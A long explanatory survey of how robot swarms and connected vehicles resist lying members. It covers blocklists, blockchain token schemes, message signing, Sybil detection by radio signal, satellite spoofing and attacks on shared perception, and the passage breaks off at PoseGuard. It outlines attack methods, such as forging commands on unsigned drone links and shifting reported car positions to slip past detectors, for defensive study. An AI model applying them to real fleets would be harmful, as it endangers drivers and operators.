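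In an example with seven robots, robots 1 and 6 report false target positions. Robots 0 and 5 drive to these positions, find nothing and make accusations. Robot 3, which can see the real target, accuses both liars. The procedure pairs 0 with 1 and 3 with 6. This blocks the liars but also robot 3, the only one that has seen the target. Robot 3 still drives towards the target and forwards messages, but the others ignore its sightings.

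The protocol needs fewer links than W-MSR. Accusations are signed, so a Byzantine robot can refuse to pass one on but cannot alter it. If there are F + 1 separate routes between any two robots, F Byzantine robots cannot block them all. Wardega and colleagues give 2F + 1 as the corresponding figure for W-MSR. Even this may not be enough, since the network of eight robots has five separate routes and fails with F = 2. New information can also spread from a single observer that the fleet has not blocked, because robots use individual sightings instead of averaging them.

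Wardega and colleagues simulated 200 honest robots and 100 Byzantine ones. Within about 400 time steps, every honest robot had blocked all 100 liars, and the swarm then followed the target with almost no error. However, 100 honest robots were also blocked, so the swarm used the observations of only 100 robots. W-MSR with F = 100 failed because the robots did not have enough neighbours. With F = 15, some of the swarm followed the target, but the liars continued to mislead the rest. The blocklist also worked when robots synchronized their clocks or estimated their own positions.

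These results depend on honest robots never accusing each other. In a real warehouse, a pallet may hide a target from a robot that should have seen it. The robot will then accuse a truthful one, and the fleet may block both. The protocol also needs a central authority to issue identities and a fixed set of robots. Most importantly, another robot must be able to observe the misbehaviour. In the patrol example by Deng and colleagues, no robot could have accused the liar, because the station sent no other robot to the checkpoints.

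*Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) allows for some of these errors, namely that robots sometimes miss an object or mistake one for another. Its method cross-checks reports to judge both the robots and the objects they report.

### Making false reports expensive

A third approach gives each robot a limited budget for influencing the group. Volker Strobel, Marco Dorigo and colleagues in Brussels have developed it since 2018 using blockchains. A blockchain is a shared record, and every participant keeps a copy. Each block of entries contains a digital fingerprint of the previous block, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. The record can also contain a program, called a smart contract, that all the robots run and get the same result from.

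*Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) compares plain averaging, W-MSR and a blockchain in simulation. The robots drive at random over a floor of black and white tiles and have to agree on the share of white tiles, which is 25%. W-MSR failed when there were more than F Byzantine robots, the number it was set to tolerate, or when one robot posed as several (a Sybil attack). The blockchain could withstand a Sybil attack, but robots had to solve computational puzzles to add blocks, which is an inefficient use of limited battery power.

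Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), replaced the puzzles with a preselected group of robots, here the whole swarm, that signs the blocks. A robot pays 40 tokens to submit an estimate. Once there are as many estimates as robots, the smart contract averages them. From the second round on, it leaves out estimates that are too far from the current group estimate. Robots whose estimates are included get their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens the others lost. If three of 16 robots submit outliers, for example, each of the other 13 gains about 9.2 tokens. Every robot also receives 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These payments let every robot take part at first, but they become so rare that a robot that keeps submitting outliers runs out of tokens.

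The team tested this with up to 24 real robots. When nine of the 24 always reported 0% white tiles, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, whereas a plain average would be about 9.4 points too low. In simulated swarms of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below 3 points. The team ran each setting only five times with real robots, but the results closely matched the simulations. A bigger limitation is that these Byzantine robots were easy to detect, because they sent either the same extreme value every time or random values.

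The computing load was modest. Average processor use on the robots' small onboard computers rose from 5% to 31%, and memory use rose from 25% to at most 41% in an hour. In a ten-hour simulation with 120 robots, the record grew to 74 megabytes. The delay is more restrictive. Blocks were at least 15 seconds apart, so a fleet could use such a system to agree on a map or exclude a robot, but not to decide when to brake.

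Lost connections can also split a swarm into groups that may add different blocks. When the groups reconnect, the robots keep one version of the record and have to resubmit entries that were only in the other. In the test with the lowest robot density, most robots had no connection most of the time. The swarm still reached agreement, but it took longer. A longer split could give an attacker a majority within one group. If more than half of all the robots are Byzantine, nobody can trust the record.

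### Forgiving a brief fault

The token scheme also penalized honest robots. In a ten-hour simulation, two of them happened to send poor estimates at the start, when they had seen only a few tiles. They lost tokens and continued to earn much less than the other honest robots.

Permanent exclusion would be harsher still. If each robot had a 1% chance per day of a brief fault that made the others block it for good, only about 37% of the fleet would remain unblocked after 100 days. *Forgive and forget* (Ashkenazi, Dolev and colleagues, 2023) argues that robots have to clear their records periodically, because otherwise a robot eventually cannot cooperate with any other. In the paper's method, several robots surround the suspect and stop it from moving until the records are cleared, while the rest continue to patrol or clean. The argument for forgiving is convincing, but the method assumes that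 robots immediately recognise any departure from the program, which is rarely possible outside a model. Forgiveness also gives a real attacker another chance, so it makes most sense where one more false report would do little harm.

Pacheco and colleagues chose a compromise in their 2025 experiment. A robot that votes with the minority loses the tokens it has staked, and with them some of its weight in later votes. It can still take part and regain weight by reporting correctly. The system also creates new tokens for the majority after each decision, so a robot that stays silent gradually loses influence too.

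A decision requires reports from robots that hold two-thirds of the tokens available for it. If the threshold were higher, attackers with less than a third of the tokens could block every decision by staying silent. They could hold a majority of the tokens among the robots that had reported if it were lower. The one-third limit therefore applies again, even though the robots sign their messages, because the group cannot wait for robots that may never answer.

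### Tests with coordinated attackers

The attacks on the real robots in this experiment failed, but they slowed the group down. One or two attackers increased the time to agreement by less than half, while three or four increased it sharply. Some attackers formed a wall in front of the landmark, so the other robots could not get close enough to read its tag. Rules about messages do little against this kind of blocking. It delayed the group as much as the worst message attack did, and the attackers lost reputation more slowly.

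Four attackers out of twelve is exactly one third, so a single fault in an honest robot can change the result. In 5 of 400 longer simulated runs, the attackers ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. More often, they lost influence after the first correct decision, and the average time to agreement fell from 6 to 3.7 minutes. Larger swarms can tolerate a larger number of attackers, such as 16 out of 48, but they must collect reports from more robots before deciding.

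Robots that lie more subtly defeat the simpler token scheme. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) simulated Byzantine robots that always reported about 9 percentage points less than the current group estimate. The smart contract rejected only values more than 10 points away, so these robots kept their tokens and dragged the estimate towards zero. The scheme also failed when half the robots lied from the start. The liars pushed the estimate so low that the correct value of 25% counted as an outlier, and honest robots that joined later could not correct it.

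Zakir and colleagues let the robots vote each other out. Each robot uses its own method to list suspects, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. Because the methods are not public, a lying robot cannot keep its lies just below a known detection threshold. New robots may vote only after contributing a certain number of valid estimates.

This waiting period made a large difference in a simulation where twelve honest robots faced only Byzantine newcomers, and two more joined for each robot the swarm removed. The Byzantine share reached 100% when newcomers could vote after one valid estimate. When they needed ten, it rose as high as 80% but ended below a third, although recovery was easier because no new Byzantine robots joined in the last 15 minutes. Tests with eight real robots showed a similar pattern across four settings, with one trial per setting.

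The swarm also expelled honest robots. The detection method treated nearly identical estimates from three or more robots as a possible sign of collusion, but honest robots also report nearly the same value once they have measured the floor well. The simulated liars began to lie as soon as they joined, but a more patient attacker could have its robots report correctly ten times before voting out the honest ones.

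## Can a robot tell who is really sending a message?

Votes, accusations and token budgets only work if the robots know who sent each message. A digital signature can establish this if the operator has turned signing on and can withdraw the right to sign from a robot that misbehaves. Without signatures, robots can get some evidence of who sent a message from the directions its radio signal arrives in.

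### Forged, altered and replayed messages

Anyone with a suitable transmitter can forge a message by putting a robot's name in it. An attacker who relays messages between two robots can also alter a genuine one, for example by changing "shelf 14" to "shelf 41". In a replay, the attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. Yesterday's command to stop could stop the robot again today, even if the attacker cannot read the command.

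MAVLink, a protocol for communication between drones and ground stations, has an optional defence against all three. The drone and the ground station hold the same secret key. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the sender puts the key, the message and the time through a hash function, a calculation whose result nobody can practically predict without the key. The first 48 bits of the result are the signature. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the signatures differ. A forger who guesses the signature has about one chance in 281 trillion of being right on each attempt.

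A replayed message still has a valid signature, so the receiver also checks its timestamp. It discards a message that is older than the last one from the same sender, or more than a minute behind its own clock. The attacker cannot change the timestamp, because the signature would no longer match.

The time check fails if the receiver's clock is wrong. PX4, an open-source flight control program, saves the time when a drone shuts down properly, but PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* notes that most people pull out the battery instead. The saved time is then usually when somebody last set the key. Until the drone gets the correct time, for example from satellites, it might accept messages that an attacker recorded after the saved time.

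Another weakness of a shared key is that anyone who holds it can sign messages as any other holder. If a whole fleet uses one key, an attacker who extracts it from a single captured drone can forge messages to all the others.

### Certificates for vehicles that have never met

Cars from different manufacturers cannot all share a secret key. The standard for securing direct vehicle radio, IEEE 1609.2, therefore gives each sender a private key for signing and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A certificate from a trusted authority contains the public key, how long the certificate is valid and the kinds of message the holder may send. For example, an ordinary car's certificate would not let it send messages as a traffic light. These permissions must be narrow because a valid certificate that allows too much can give its holder control of other machines, as happened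 with robot vacuums.

When a car receives a signed message, it does the following:

1. It finds the sender's certificate and checks the authority's signature on it.
2. It checks that the certificate is still valid, allows this kind of message and is not on a list of revoked certificates.
3. It uses the public key to check the signature on the message.
4. It checks that the message is recent and comes from a plausible place.

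*Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (2026) gives the size of a signed message from a car. It totals 301 bytes, made up of 39 for the car's position and movement, 28 for the header, 64 for the signature and 170 for the certificate. To save radio capacity, cars include the full certificate only in every fifth message. The other messages carry an 8-byte reference to it, which reduces them to 139 bytes. At the usual ten messages per second, a car that has just come into range may have to wait up to half a second before it can check the sender, or longer if the message with the certificate gets lost. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres in half a second.

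The whole system depends on the root authority, whose certificate is used to verify all the other authorities. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) points out that an attacker who compromised the root authority could forge its signatures and effectively control the entire system.

### Why revocation takes time

A car that always used the same certificate would be easy to track. Cars therefore use pseudonym certificates, which do not contain the owner's identity, and change them regularly. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the US system, the Security Credential Management System (SCMS), in which several organisations share the task of issuing these certificates. But this privacy makes it harder to exclude a car that sends false messages, because the car may hold many certificates that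 appear unrelated.

*Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) compares how the US and European systems revoke a car's credentials. The US system sends all cars a list of revoked certificates. One entry can cover all of a car's pseudonym certificates, which keeps the list short, but checking each message against it takes much longer. The European system refuses to issue new pseudonym certificates to the offending car and waits for the old ones to expire. Because these can be valid for weeks, the car can continue to send signed false messages after the authorities have identified it. Shorter lifetimes would reduce the delay, but every car would have to request new certificates more often.

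A revocation list can also arrive too late. If two cars with a radio range of 300 metres approach each other, each travelling at 20 metres per second, they are in range for only 15 seconds. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) notes that a car can enter and leave the range of a compromised car before learning of the revocation. Before the authority revokes anything, somebody has to notice the false messages, report them and convince it to act.

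Roadside units can speed up delivery by storing the full revocation list and sending each car only the entries relevant to its location. In tests of such a system, *Token-based Vehicular Security System (TVSS)* (2024) reports 13 times less communication for revocation than in other systems. The system needs roadside units wherever the cars drive, however.

A car could also delete its own certificates when ordered to. This requires a protected chip or processor area that holds the keys and carries out the order even if an attacker controls the rest of the car. In earlier designs, the protected part also deleted the keys if it stopped receiving regular signals from the authority. But an attacker could let these signals through and block only the order. Scopelliti and colleagues designed a version with a maximum delay and proved that this limit holds even if an attacker blocks or delays orders.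 The protected part relies on time signals from the authority, since the attacker might control the car's clock. If the attacker extracts the keys, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Protection that is off by default

Many robots run on ROS 2, open-source software for warehouse robots, self-driving cars and many other machines. Its security extensions can check identities, encrypt messages and limit what each program may send or receive. According to ROS's current documentation, these extensions are off by default, even when the necessary keys and certificates are present. After a developer turns them on, a program with faulty security files still starts without protection unless the developer also changes a second setting.

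A fleet can therefore run unprotected without anyone deciding that it should. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, reports that teams often leave security out altogether because the setup is complicated. The security extensions have also had flaws. The survey describes a 2022 study in which Deng and colleagues found three design flaws that let a participant keep access it should no longer have. In a 2025 demonstration, tampered versions of the setup tools leaked the keys while creating them, so an attacker could later pose as a legitimate robot.

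MAVLink messages are also unsigned and unencrypted by default. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* warns that on an unsecured link, any device that can reach the drone can change its flight plan or end its flight. In March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory that classed this as missing authentication for a critical function. ArduPilot, another widely used flight control program, also leaves it to the user to turn on signing, according to its *MAVLink2 Signing*.

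In the current version of PX4, storing a key on the drone turns on signing for all its links. The operator has to store the key before the drone uses an untrusted link, because until then anyone who can reach the drone can install their own key and lock the operator out. Even with signing on, the drone accepts a few kinds of unsigned messages, including warnings about nearby aircraft and possible collisions. An attacker could forge these warnings, which matters most if the drone takes evasive action automatically.

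These defaults do not show how many commercial fleets are unprotected, because PX4 leaves security to the companies that build and run the drones. Those companies can also protect the whole link with an encrypted radio or a virtual private network. A buyer cannot tell from the software's name which protection is active and would have to ask.

### One robot under three names

Identity matters especially when robots vote or average their values. Take again the robots that read 20, 21, 19, 20 and 60 degrees and use the W-MSR filter, set to tolerate one faulty neighbour. The filter kept the good robots close to 20. Now suppose that the robot reporting 60 appears under three names. A robot at 20 drops one of the three 60s and the 19, and averages the rest with its own value:

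(20 + 20 + 21 + 60 + 60) / 5 = 36.2

After another round it is at 45.7, and it continues towards 60. Only one of the five robots is lying, but it has three of the seven names, which is more than the filter can handle.

Signatures prevent a Sybil attack, in which one sender poses as several, if each robot has exactly one certificate. Pseudonym certificates weaken this protection, because a car that holds several valid ones at once can pose as several cars. Software can look for cars that move in impossible ways, but *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* warns that invented cars that move plausibly could evade this check.

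### Recognising a transmitter by its signal

In a Sybil attack, one transmitter sends messages under many names, but they all come from the same place. *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact to detect such attacks without certificates. A radio signal reaches a receiver both directly and by reflecting off walls and objects. The signal's strength from each direction forms a pattern that depends on the sender's position and surroundings, so messages from one transmitter have nearly the same pattern whatever names they contain.

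Measuring the pattern normally takes a large array of antennas. In this method, a drone with two antennas and an ordinary Wi-Fi card spins on the spot and combines measurements from different angles. It uses the ratio between the signals at the two antennas, so an attacker cannot disguise a transmitter by changing its power. The software then calculates a confidence value for each sender:

confidence = honesty × (1 − similarity to sender 1) × (1 − similarity to sender 2) × …

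A sender's honesty is high if its signal comes from the direction of the position it reports. The similarity between two senders is close to 1 if their patterns are almost the same. For example, a sender with an honesty of 0.9 and similarities of 0.05 and 0.02 to two others gets a confidence of 0.84. If one similarity rises to 0.95, the confidence falls to 0.04.

Gil and colleagues tested the method in a room with ten small ground robots and a drone, which had to identify the false names. In the attacks, one ground robot invented two to nine additional robots. The drone classified any sender with a confidence below 0.5 as false. The researchers compared the method with a simpler one that uses only signal strength.

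| Attacker | False names detected | Honest robots wrongly flagged | Detected by signal strength | Wrongly flagged by signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Changing its power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

They also tested both methods on a delivery drone with two real customers and six invented ones. With no defence, it would have flown 41.8 metres on average to visit them all. It flew 20.9 metres with the signal-strength method and 12.1 metres with the new one, compared with 10.9 metres if it had known which customers were real.

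The method depends on reflections to tell apart two robots that are in the same direction from the drone. In a chamber that absorbed almost all reflections, the drone mistook an honest robot for a false one when the honest robot was directly in line with the attacker. The two had to be at least 3 degrees apart for the drone to distinguish them, which is 0.6 metres at a distance of 12 metres but 5.2 metres at 100 metres. In the room, reflections allowed the drone to tell them apart even when they were in line. An open field is more like the chamber, so the good indoor results may not apply to a drone show.

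The experiment also assumed that each attacking robot had only one antenna. An attacker with several transmitters in different places could produce several different patterns. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) argues that methods that need several antennas are too bulky for small robots, and proposes using one antenna with small tags that reflect the signal in a controlled way.

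### Averaging while trust is still uncertain

Radio noise makes any single measurement of this kind unreliable, but a robot can become more certain by collecting many. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta and colleagues, June 2025) combines this evidence with averaging. For each message from robot j, robot i uses the radio signal to compute a trust score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 suggests an honest sender. Robot i subtracts 0.5 from each score, adds up the results and trusts j as long as the total is not negative. With scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, for example, the total goes from 0.1 to −0.1 and then −0.2, so i stops trusting j after the second message.

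In every round, each robot updates its value as follows:

x_i(t+1) = λ_t x_i(0) + (1 − λ_t) Σ_j w_ij(t) x_j(t)

The sum is the average of the robot's own current value and the values of the neighbours it trusts. The confidence parameter λ_t sets how much weight the robot gives to its own first measurement, x_i(0), rather than to this average. It starts high, when the robot knows little about its neighbours, and falls towards zero. Suppose a robot at 20 degrees still trusts all four others, including the one reporting 60. Plain averaging would take it to 28 in the first round. With λ_0 = 0.9, it moves only to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 28 = 20.8.

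Ballotta and colleagues proved that the honest robots reach agreement with probability 1 under three conditions. Trust scores must average above 0.5 for honest senders and below 0.5 for malicious ones, λ_t must fall to zero, and the honest robots must have enough links to reach agreement if the malicious ones were absent. The chance of misjudging a neighbour then falls exponentially with the number of messages, so after some finite time every robot has classified all its neighbours correctly.

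The network does not have to be r-robust here, because the robots eventually ignore only the malicious senders, leaving ordinary averaging among honest robots. W-MSR needs the spare links of an r-robust network because it discards honest values too. With this method, the designer also does not have to guess the number of malicious robots.

The robots may still agree on a slightly wrong value, because some false messages influence them before they identify the senders. The paper gives an upper bound on this error. If λ_t falls slowly, the error is smaller but agreement takes longer.

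The team simulated two groups of ten vehicles that had to agree on a speed while ten malicious vehicles all reported the maximum of 40. Every honest vehicle had two honest and two malicious neighbours. W-MSR would have had to allow for two liars, so it could have discarded all four neighbours' values. The trust scores were wrong for about 40% of malicious messages and 35% of honest ones. Over 1,000 runs, the average error was 0.027, compared with 0.14 for an earlier method in which the vehicles did nothing but collect trust scores for the first 200 rounds.

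Weak trust scores take a long time to become useful. In this simulation, a malicious vehicle's average score was about 0.43. At that average, it takes about 450 messages, or 45 seconds at ten messages per second, before the mathematical bound guarantees a less than 1% chance that the vehicle is still trusted. If the average score were 0.3, 58 messages would be enough.

The simulation assumed that every message arrived immediately and without errors. Before the robots start, the designer also has to choose how λ_t falls. More fundamentally, more messages correct random errors but not constant ones. An honest robot that stands in line with an attacker in an open field may get a low score every time, so the others would never learn to trust it. The method also does not judge the content of messages, so an honest robot with a stuck thermometer would keep a good score and could pull the others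 to 60 degrees.

### An honest robot in the wrong place

A robot can also send a false position because somebody has transmitted false signals to its satellite receiver. The receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with false ones. The robot then signs and broadcasts the wrong position, and its message passes every check of who sent it.

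Ships have the same problem, because they broadcast their satellite position by radio to avoid collisions. On 10 May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea. Its broadcasts had shown it many kilometres from its real position. Windward, a company that analyses ship movements, attributed the accident to interference with satellite navigation.

Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation data, which offers some protection because a suitable receiver can detect fake data. However, an attacker can record genuine signals and retransmit them with a delay. This attack, called a replay, works because the delay changes the position the receiver calculates.

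A robot can compare its satellite position with its own movement. This easily exposes a jump of 500 metres in a second, but not a slow drift. A car at 20 metres per second covers 1,200 metres in a minute, so if its wheel sensors are accurate to 1%, its own estimate may be wrong by 12 metres. A false signal that shifts the position by 0.1 metres per second moves it only 6 metres in that time, which is within that margin of error but enough to put the car in the wrong lane. Comparing camera or lidar data with a map can catch this drift if there are recognisable objects nearby.

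A fleet can also detect false satellite signals by comparing its robots' positions. All receivers that pick up false signals from the same transmitter calculate nearly the same position, wherever they really are. If two robots' cameras show that they are 20 metres apart but their satellite coordinates are the same, at least one satellite position must be wrong.

Robots that receive the broadcast can also compare the reported position with the direction of the radio signal, as in the honesty test by Gil and colleagues. If a robot 50 metres away reports a position 10 metres to the side of its real one, the two directions differ by about 11 degrees. The typical error in direction in the group's experiment was under 3 degrees, though over much shorter distances. The robot would get a low confidence value even though it was honest, and the others would be right to ignore its position until its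 receiver recovered.

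## Can a vehicle trust what other vehicles say they see?

A vehicle can check reports about places its own sensors can see, but the most useful reports are about places they can't. It needs other vehicles that can see the same spot to check those. Several defences compare the vehicles' data automatically and work fairly well against crude fabrications, but most fail when an attacker shifts a real car's reported position by half a metre.

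### Where false data gets in

Collaborative perception reveals hidden objects and also helps vehicles detect distant ones, which a single lidar hits with only a few laser points. In tests on simulated lidar data, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, measured an average precision of 82 out of 100 with two vehicles and 93 with six. This score falls when the software misses, invents or misplaces objects.

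The same expression describes early, intermediate and late fusion:

y = g(f(V), f(A), f(X₁), …, f(X_N))

V is the vehicle's own sensor data, and A and X₁ to X_N are the other vehicles' data. The function f processes data before it is sent, g merges everything and detects objects, and y is the result. In early fusion, f leaves the laser points almost unchanged. In intermediate fusion, f produces a feature map, a grid of the surroundings with a set of numbers for each cell. In late fusion, f is a complete detector and returns boxes that mark the objects.

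Early fusion needs too much radio capacity for most uses. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of one lidar frame as 4 megabytes. At ten frames per second, one car would send 320 megabits per second, far more than the 20 MHz channel described in the paper can carry. Most research on attacks and defences therefore deals with feature maps.

An attacker who controls vehicle A replaces f(A) with f(A) + δ, where δ is a change calculated to cause a particular error in y. Vehicle A signs the data after this change, so its signature is still valid.

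### Inventing and erasing objects

Tu and colleagues were the first to attack shared feature maps. Their attacker made changes too small to stand out. When it was one of two vehicles, the score fell from 82 to 8. With six vehicles, the score fell only from 93 to 76, because the five unaltered feature maps diluted the altered one. When three of the six vehicles were attackers and coordinated their changes, the score fell to 35.

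Training the detection model on attacked examples almost cancelled the effect of a single attacker. But with four vehicles, the score of a model trained against one attacker still fell to 75 when there were three attackers, so the developer has to train it against enough attackers in advance. An attacker who didn't know the victim's model had almost no effect, unless they intercepted feature maps and used them to train a substitute model, which lowered the score for two vehicles to 72.

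This attack caused errors all over the scene. Zhang, Jin and colleagues reproduced it in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) and found that it added an average of 56 false objects per frame. Some were off the road, where a person or a simple check would notice them. The researchers developed attacks that change only one chosen place. The attacker invents a car in raw data by calculating where its laser beams would have hit one, and alters a feature map using its own copy of the detection model. It prepares each change from the previous frame, a tenth of a second earlier, so its messages are not late.

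The team tried this on 300 simulated scenes for each kind of attack, with three to five connected cars in each scene:

| What the vehicles share | Attacker invents an object | Attacker erases an object |
|---|---|---|
| Raw laser points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object boxes | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Erasing an object from a list of boxes almost never works, because any uncompromised vehicle that sees the object still lists it. The success rates for invented objects are based on a lenient test, since the team counted any detection that overlapped the intended place at all.

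Zhang and colleagues also recorded data from three real cars at a test site and ran the attacks on the recordings, using Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one case, a car turning right at a green light stopped for a vehicle that did not exist. In another, a car pulled out of a parking place while the attacker hid a vehicle approaching from behind. The attack failed in the last 5 of 50 frames, but by then it was too late to brake, and Apollo reported a collision.

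As a defence, the team had each car send a simple map of the road that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. The receiving car combines these maps and compares the result with the detected objects. An object in an area that an honest car marked as free is probably invented, and an occupied area without a detected object suggests that somebody erased one. Each map is about 10 kilobytes, and the whole check takes 92 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues reported that the check detected 91.5% of attacks with 3% false alarms, though their simulation results for individual attacks were lower, at 81% to 84%.

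The check works only if at least one honest car can see the place in question. In the simulated scenes, honest cars' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. A real road with few connected cars would have less coverage, especially in the hidden areas where a driver most needs help.

An attacker can also send a false map. Wang and colleagues object that the attacker can deliberately contradict the honest maps, because the software treats disputed areas as unknown and does not check them. However, the receiving car always trusts its own map, so it can detect an attacker who contradicts that map. The objection still holds for areas that the car cannot see.

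### Gaining more weight than honest vehicles

Newer fusion software does not give every feature map the same weight. It calculates a relevance score for each vehicle's data at each place and gives the most relevant data the most weight, a technique called attention. SOMBRA, an attack by Wang and colleagues, changes a feature map so that it erases objects and also gets a higher score. Suppose N vehicles start with equal scores and the attacker raises its own by Δ. Its share of the total weight is then

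e^Δ / (e^Δ + N − 1).

With five vehicles, raising the score by 3 increases the attacker's share from 20% to 83%. With 50 vehicles, the same change increases it from 2% to 29%, and raising the score by 6 increases it to 89%. Adding honest vehicles therefore protects much less than it did against the attack by Tu and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues tested the SOMBRA attack on OPV2V, a widely used dataset of simulated traffic with two to five connected cars. The attack erased a chosen object from the merged result in 78% to 99.6% of frames, depending on the fusion model, even when the victim's own lidar could detect the object. The attacker received messages only from the victim and did not know what other cars were sending. In a simulated traffic jam with 50 connected cars, every model missed at least 71% of the objects, although one already missed 40% without an attack.

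A defence called LUCIA measures how much each vehicle's feature map differs from all the others and gives less weight to those that differ most. This adds only about a millisecond per frame. When an attacker tried to hide an object that the victim vehicle could see for itself, LUCIA kept the object in the merged result in 86% to 95% of frames. When the victim couldn't see the object, the figure was only 38% to 72%. Part of this gap may be unavoidable, because if the attacker was the only vehicle with a view of the object, ignoring the attacker also removes the only report of it.

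LUCIA's formula is also limited because it divides a fixed total of distrust, equal to 1, among the vehicles. Each vehicle's trust score is 1 minus its share. With only two vehicles, the difference between their maps is the same from either side, so both score 0.5 whatever the attacker sends. Two attackers that differ equally from the rest would each keep a score of at least 0.5. Wang and colleagues tested only single attackers.

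ROBOSAC, an earlier defence, merges data from randomly chosen groups of vehicles until the result agrees well enough with what the car detects on its own. This exposes an attacker who causes errors everywhere. But if 70% of the objects have to match, erasing one object out of ten goes unnoticed. Against SOMBRA, ROBOSAC kept a visible target from being erased in only 3% to 7% of frames for three of the four fusion models. It also took 0.3 to 1 second per frame, but a car needs a new result about every 0.1 seconds.

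### Shifting a real car by half a metre

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that makes a real car appear up to 0.5 metres from its true position in each frame, without inventing or erasing any objects. In a move-in attack, a car in the next lane seems to drift into the victim's lane, so the victim brakes unnecessarily. In a move-out attack, a stopped car that partly blocks the lane seems to be clear of it, so the victim brakes late or not at all.

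Such a shift is too small for the usual checks to detect. In the paper's example, the occupancy check reacts when about 2.7 square metres are in conflict. A fake car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide on an empty road covers 8 square metres, but shifting the reported position of a real car that size sideways by 0.5 metres adds only 2 square metres where the road should be free. LUCIA compares whole feature maps, but the attack changes no more than about 400 of roughly 140,000 cells. In one test, the attacker's average trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

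The victim's own software then magnifies the error. A tracking program links detections from successive frames to estimate how each car is moving, and a prediction program extends that movement into the future. If the shift grows from zero to 0.5 metres over 0.3 seconds, the car seems to be moving sideways at about 1.7 metres per second. At that speed, it would move another 3.3 metres in two seconds, roughly the width of a lane. In the team's simulated scenes, shifts of up to 0.5 metres caused a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, and the predicted path was typically wrong by 3 to 5 metres.

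In every frame, the attacker observes the traffic, predicts how the cars will move, chooses the next false position and sends the altered feature map. Calculating the alteration takes about 36 milliseconds. Because honest vehicles still report the car in its true position, the attacker has to outweigh them by boosting its own features to as much as three times their normal strength.

These results depend on several assumptions. The attacker controls a car with a valid identity and knows the victim's perception model, which is realistic if all the cars use the same one. The attack can also work if the attacker knows only a different model. In one test with two different models, it moved the car close to the intended position in 87.5% of cases. The attacker does not need to know the tracking or prediction software, but the driving system must be modular, with separate programs for perception,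 tracking, prediction and planning. Zhang, Zhang and Mao did not test systems in which a single neural network performs all four tasks. A suitable car must also be near the victim.

### From recorded traffic to braking

The team first tested move-in attacks on traffic that did not react to the victim. They used 102 cases from OPV2V and 45 from V2X-Real, a dataset recorded with real vehicles and roadside sensors. They counted a case as dangerous if the other car's predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking in common driving software.

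In the simulated data, 19% to 50% of cases were dangerous, depending on the perception model and on what the attacker knew. In the recorded data, only 7% to 11% were dangerous. One likely reason is that the cars in the recorded data were further apart, with a typical predicted distance of about 7 metres before the attack, compared with 4.6 metres in the simulated data. The 102 simulated cases also come from only 13 traffic scenarios, so they are less varied than cases from 102 separate scenarios would be.

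The team used the driving simulator CARLA to test whether a car would really brake. The victim car ran a complete driving system and reacted to everything it detected. It shared data with only one other car, the attacker, so no third vehicle contradicted the false data.

Move-in attacks caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 cases. On average, the victim slowed by 11.7 km/h, or 52%, within a second. Move-out attacks increased the risk of a collision in 4 of 10 cases. The victim began to brake with less than 1.5 seconds left before impact instead of 2.6, and some runs ended in collisions at 12 to 14 km/h.

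The true rates are very uncertain because there were so few runs. The 95% confidence intervals are about 43% to 95% for unnecessary braking and 12% to 74% for the increased collision risk. The victim car was also driving slowly, at about 22 km/h in the cases the paper describes. Some attacks failed because the tracking program smoothed out the shift, and others because the planning software left enough distance. A car with large safety margins is therefore harder to attack, even if its perception is wrong.

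### Which checks notice a small shift?

Zhang, Zhang and Mao compared earlier defences with their own, PoseGuard. They set the alarm thresholds so that about 5% of harmless cases would trigger an alarm. An alarm that went off at random at the same rate would also detect about 5% of attacks.

| Defence | What it checks | Small shifts detected |
|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | Agreement among sampled groups of vehicles | At most 5%, in single frames |
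| MATE | Each vehicle's consistency over time | At most 5%, in single frames |
| Occupancy maps | Conflicts between free and occupied areas | 5–13% |
| LUCIA | Differences between whole feature maps | 4–9% |
| MADE | How each vehicle's data changes the merged features | 6–8% |
| PoseGuard | Differences between feature maps around one object | 58–84% simulated, 49–53% recorded |

ROBOSAC and MATE failed even though the single-frame tests used larger shifts, of 0.5 to 2 metres, which made the task easier. MATE's result shows that a record of past behaviour helps little if every message looks plausible.

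PoseGuard works in three steps:

1. It selects the objects whose predicted paths come close to the car's own planned path.
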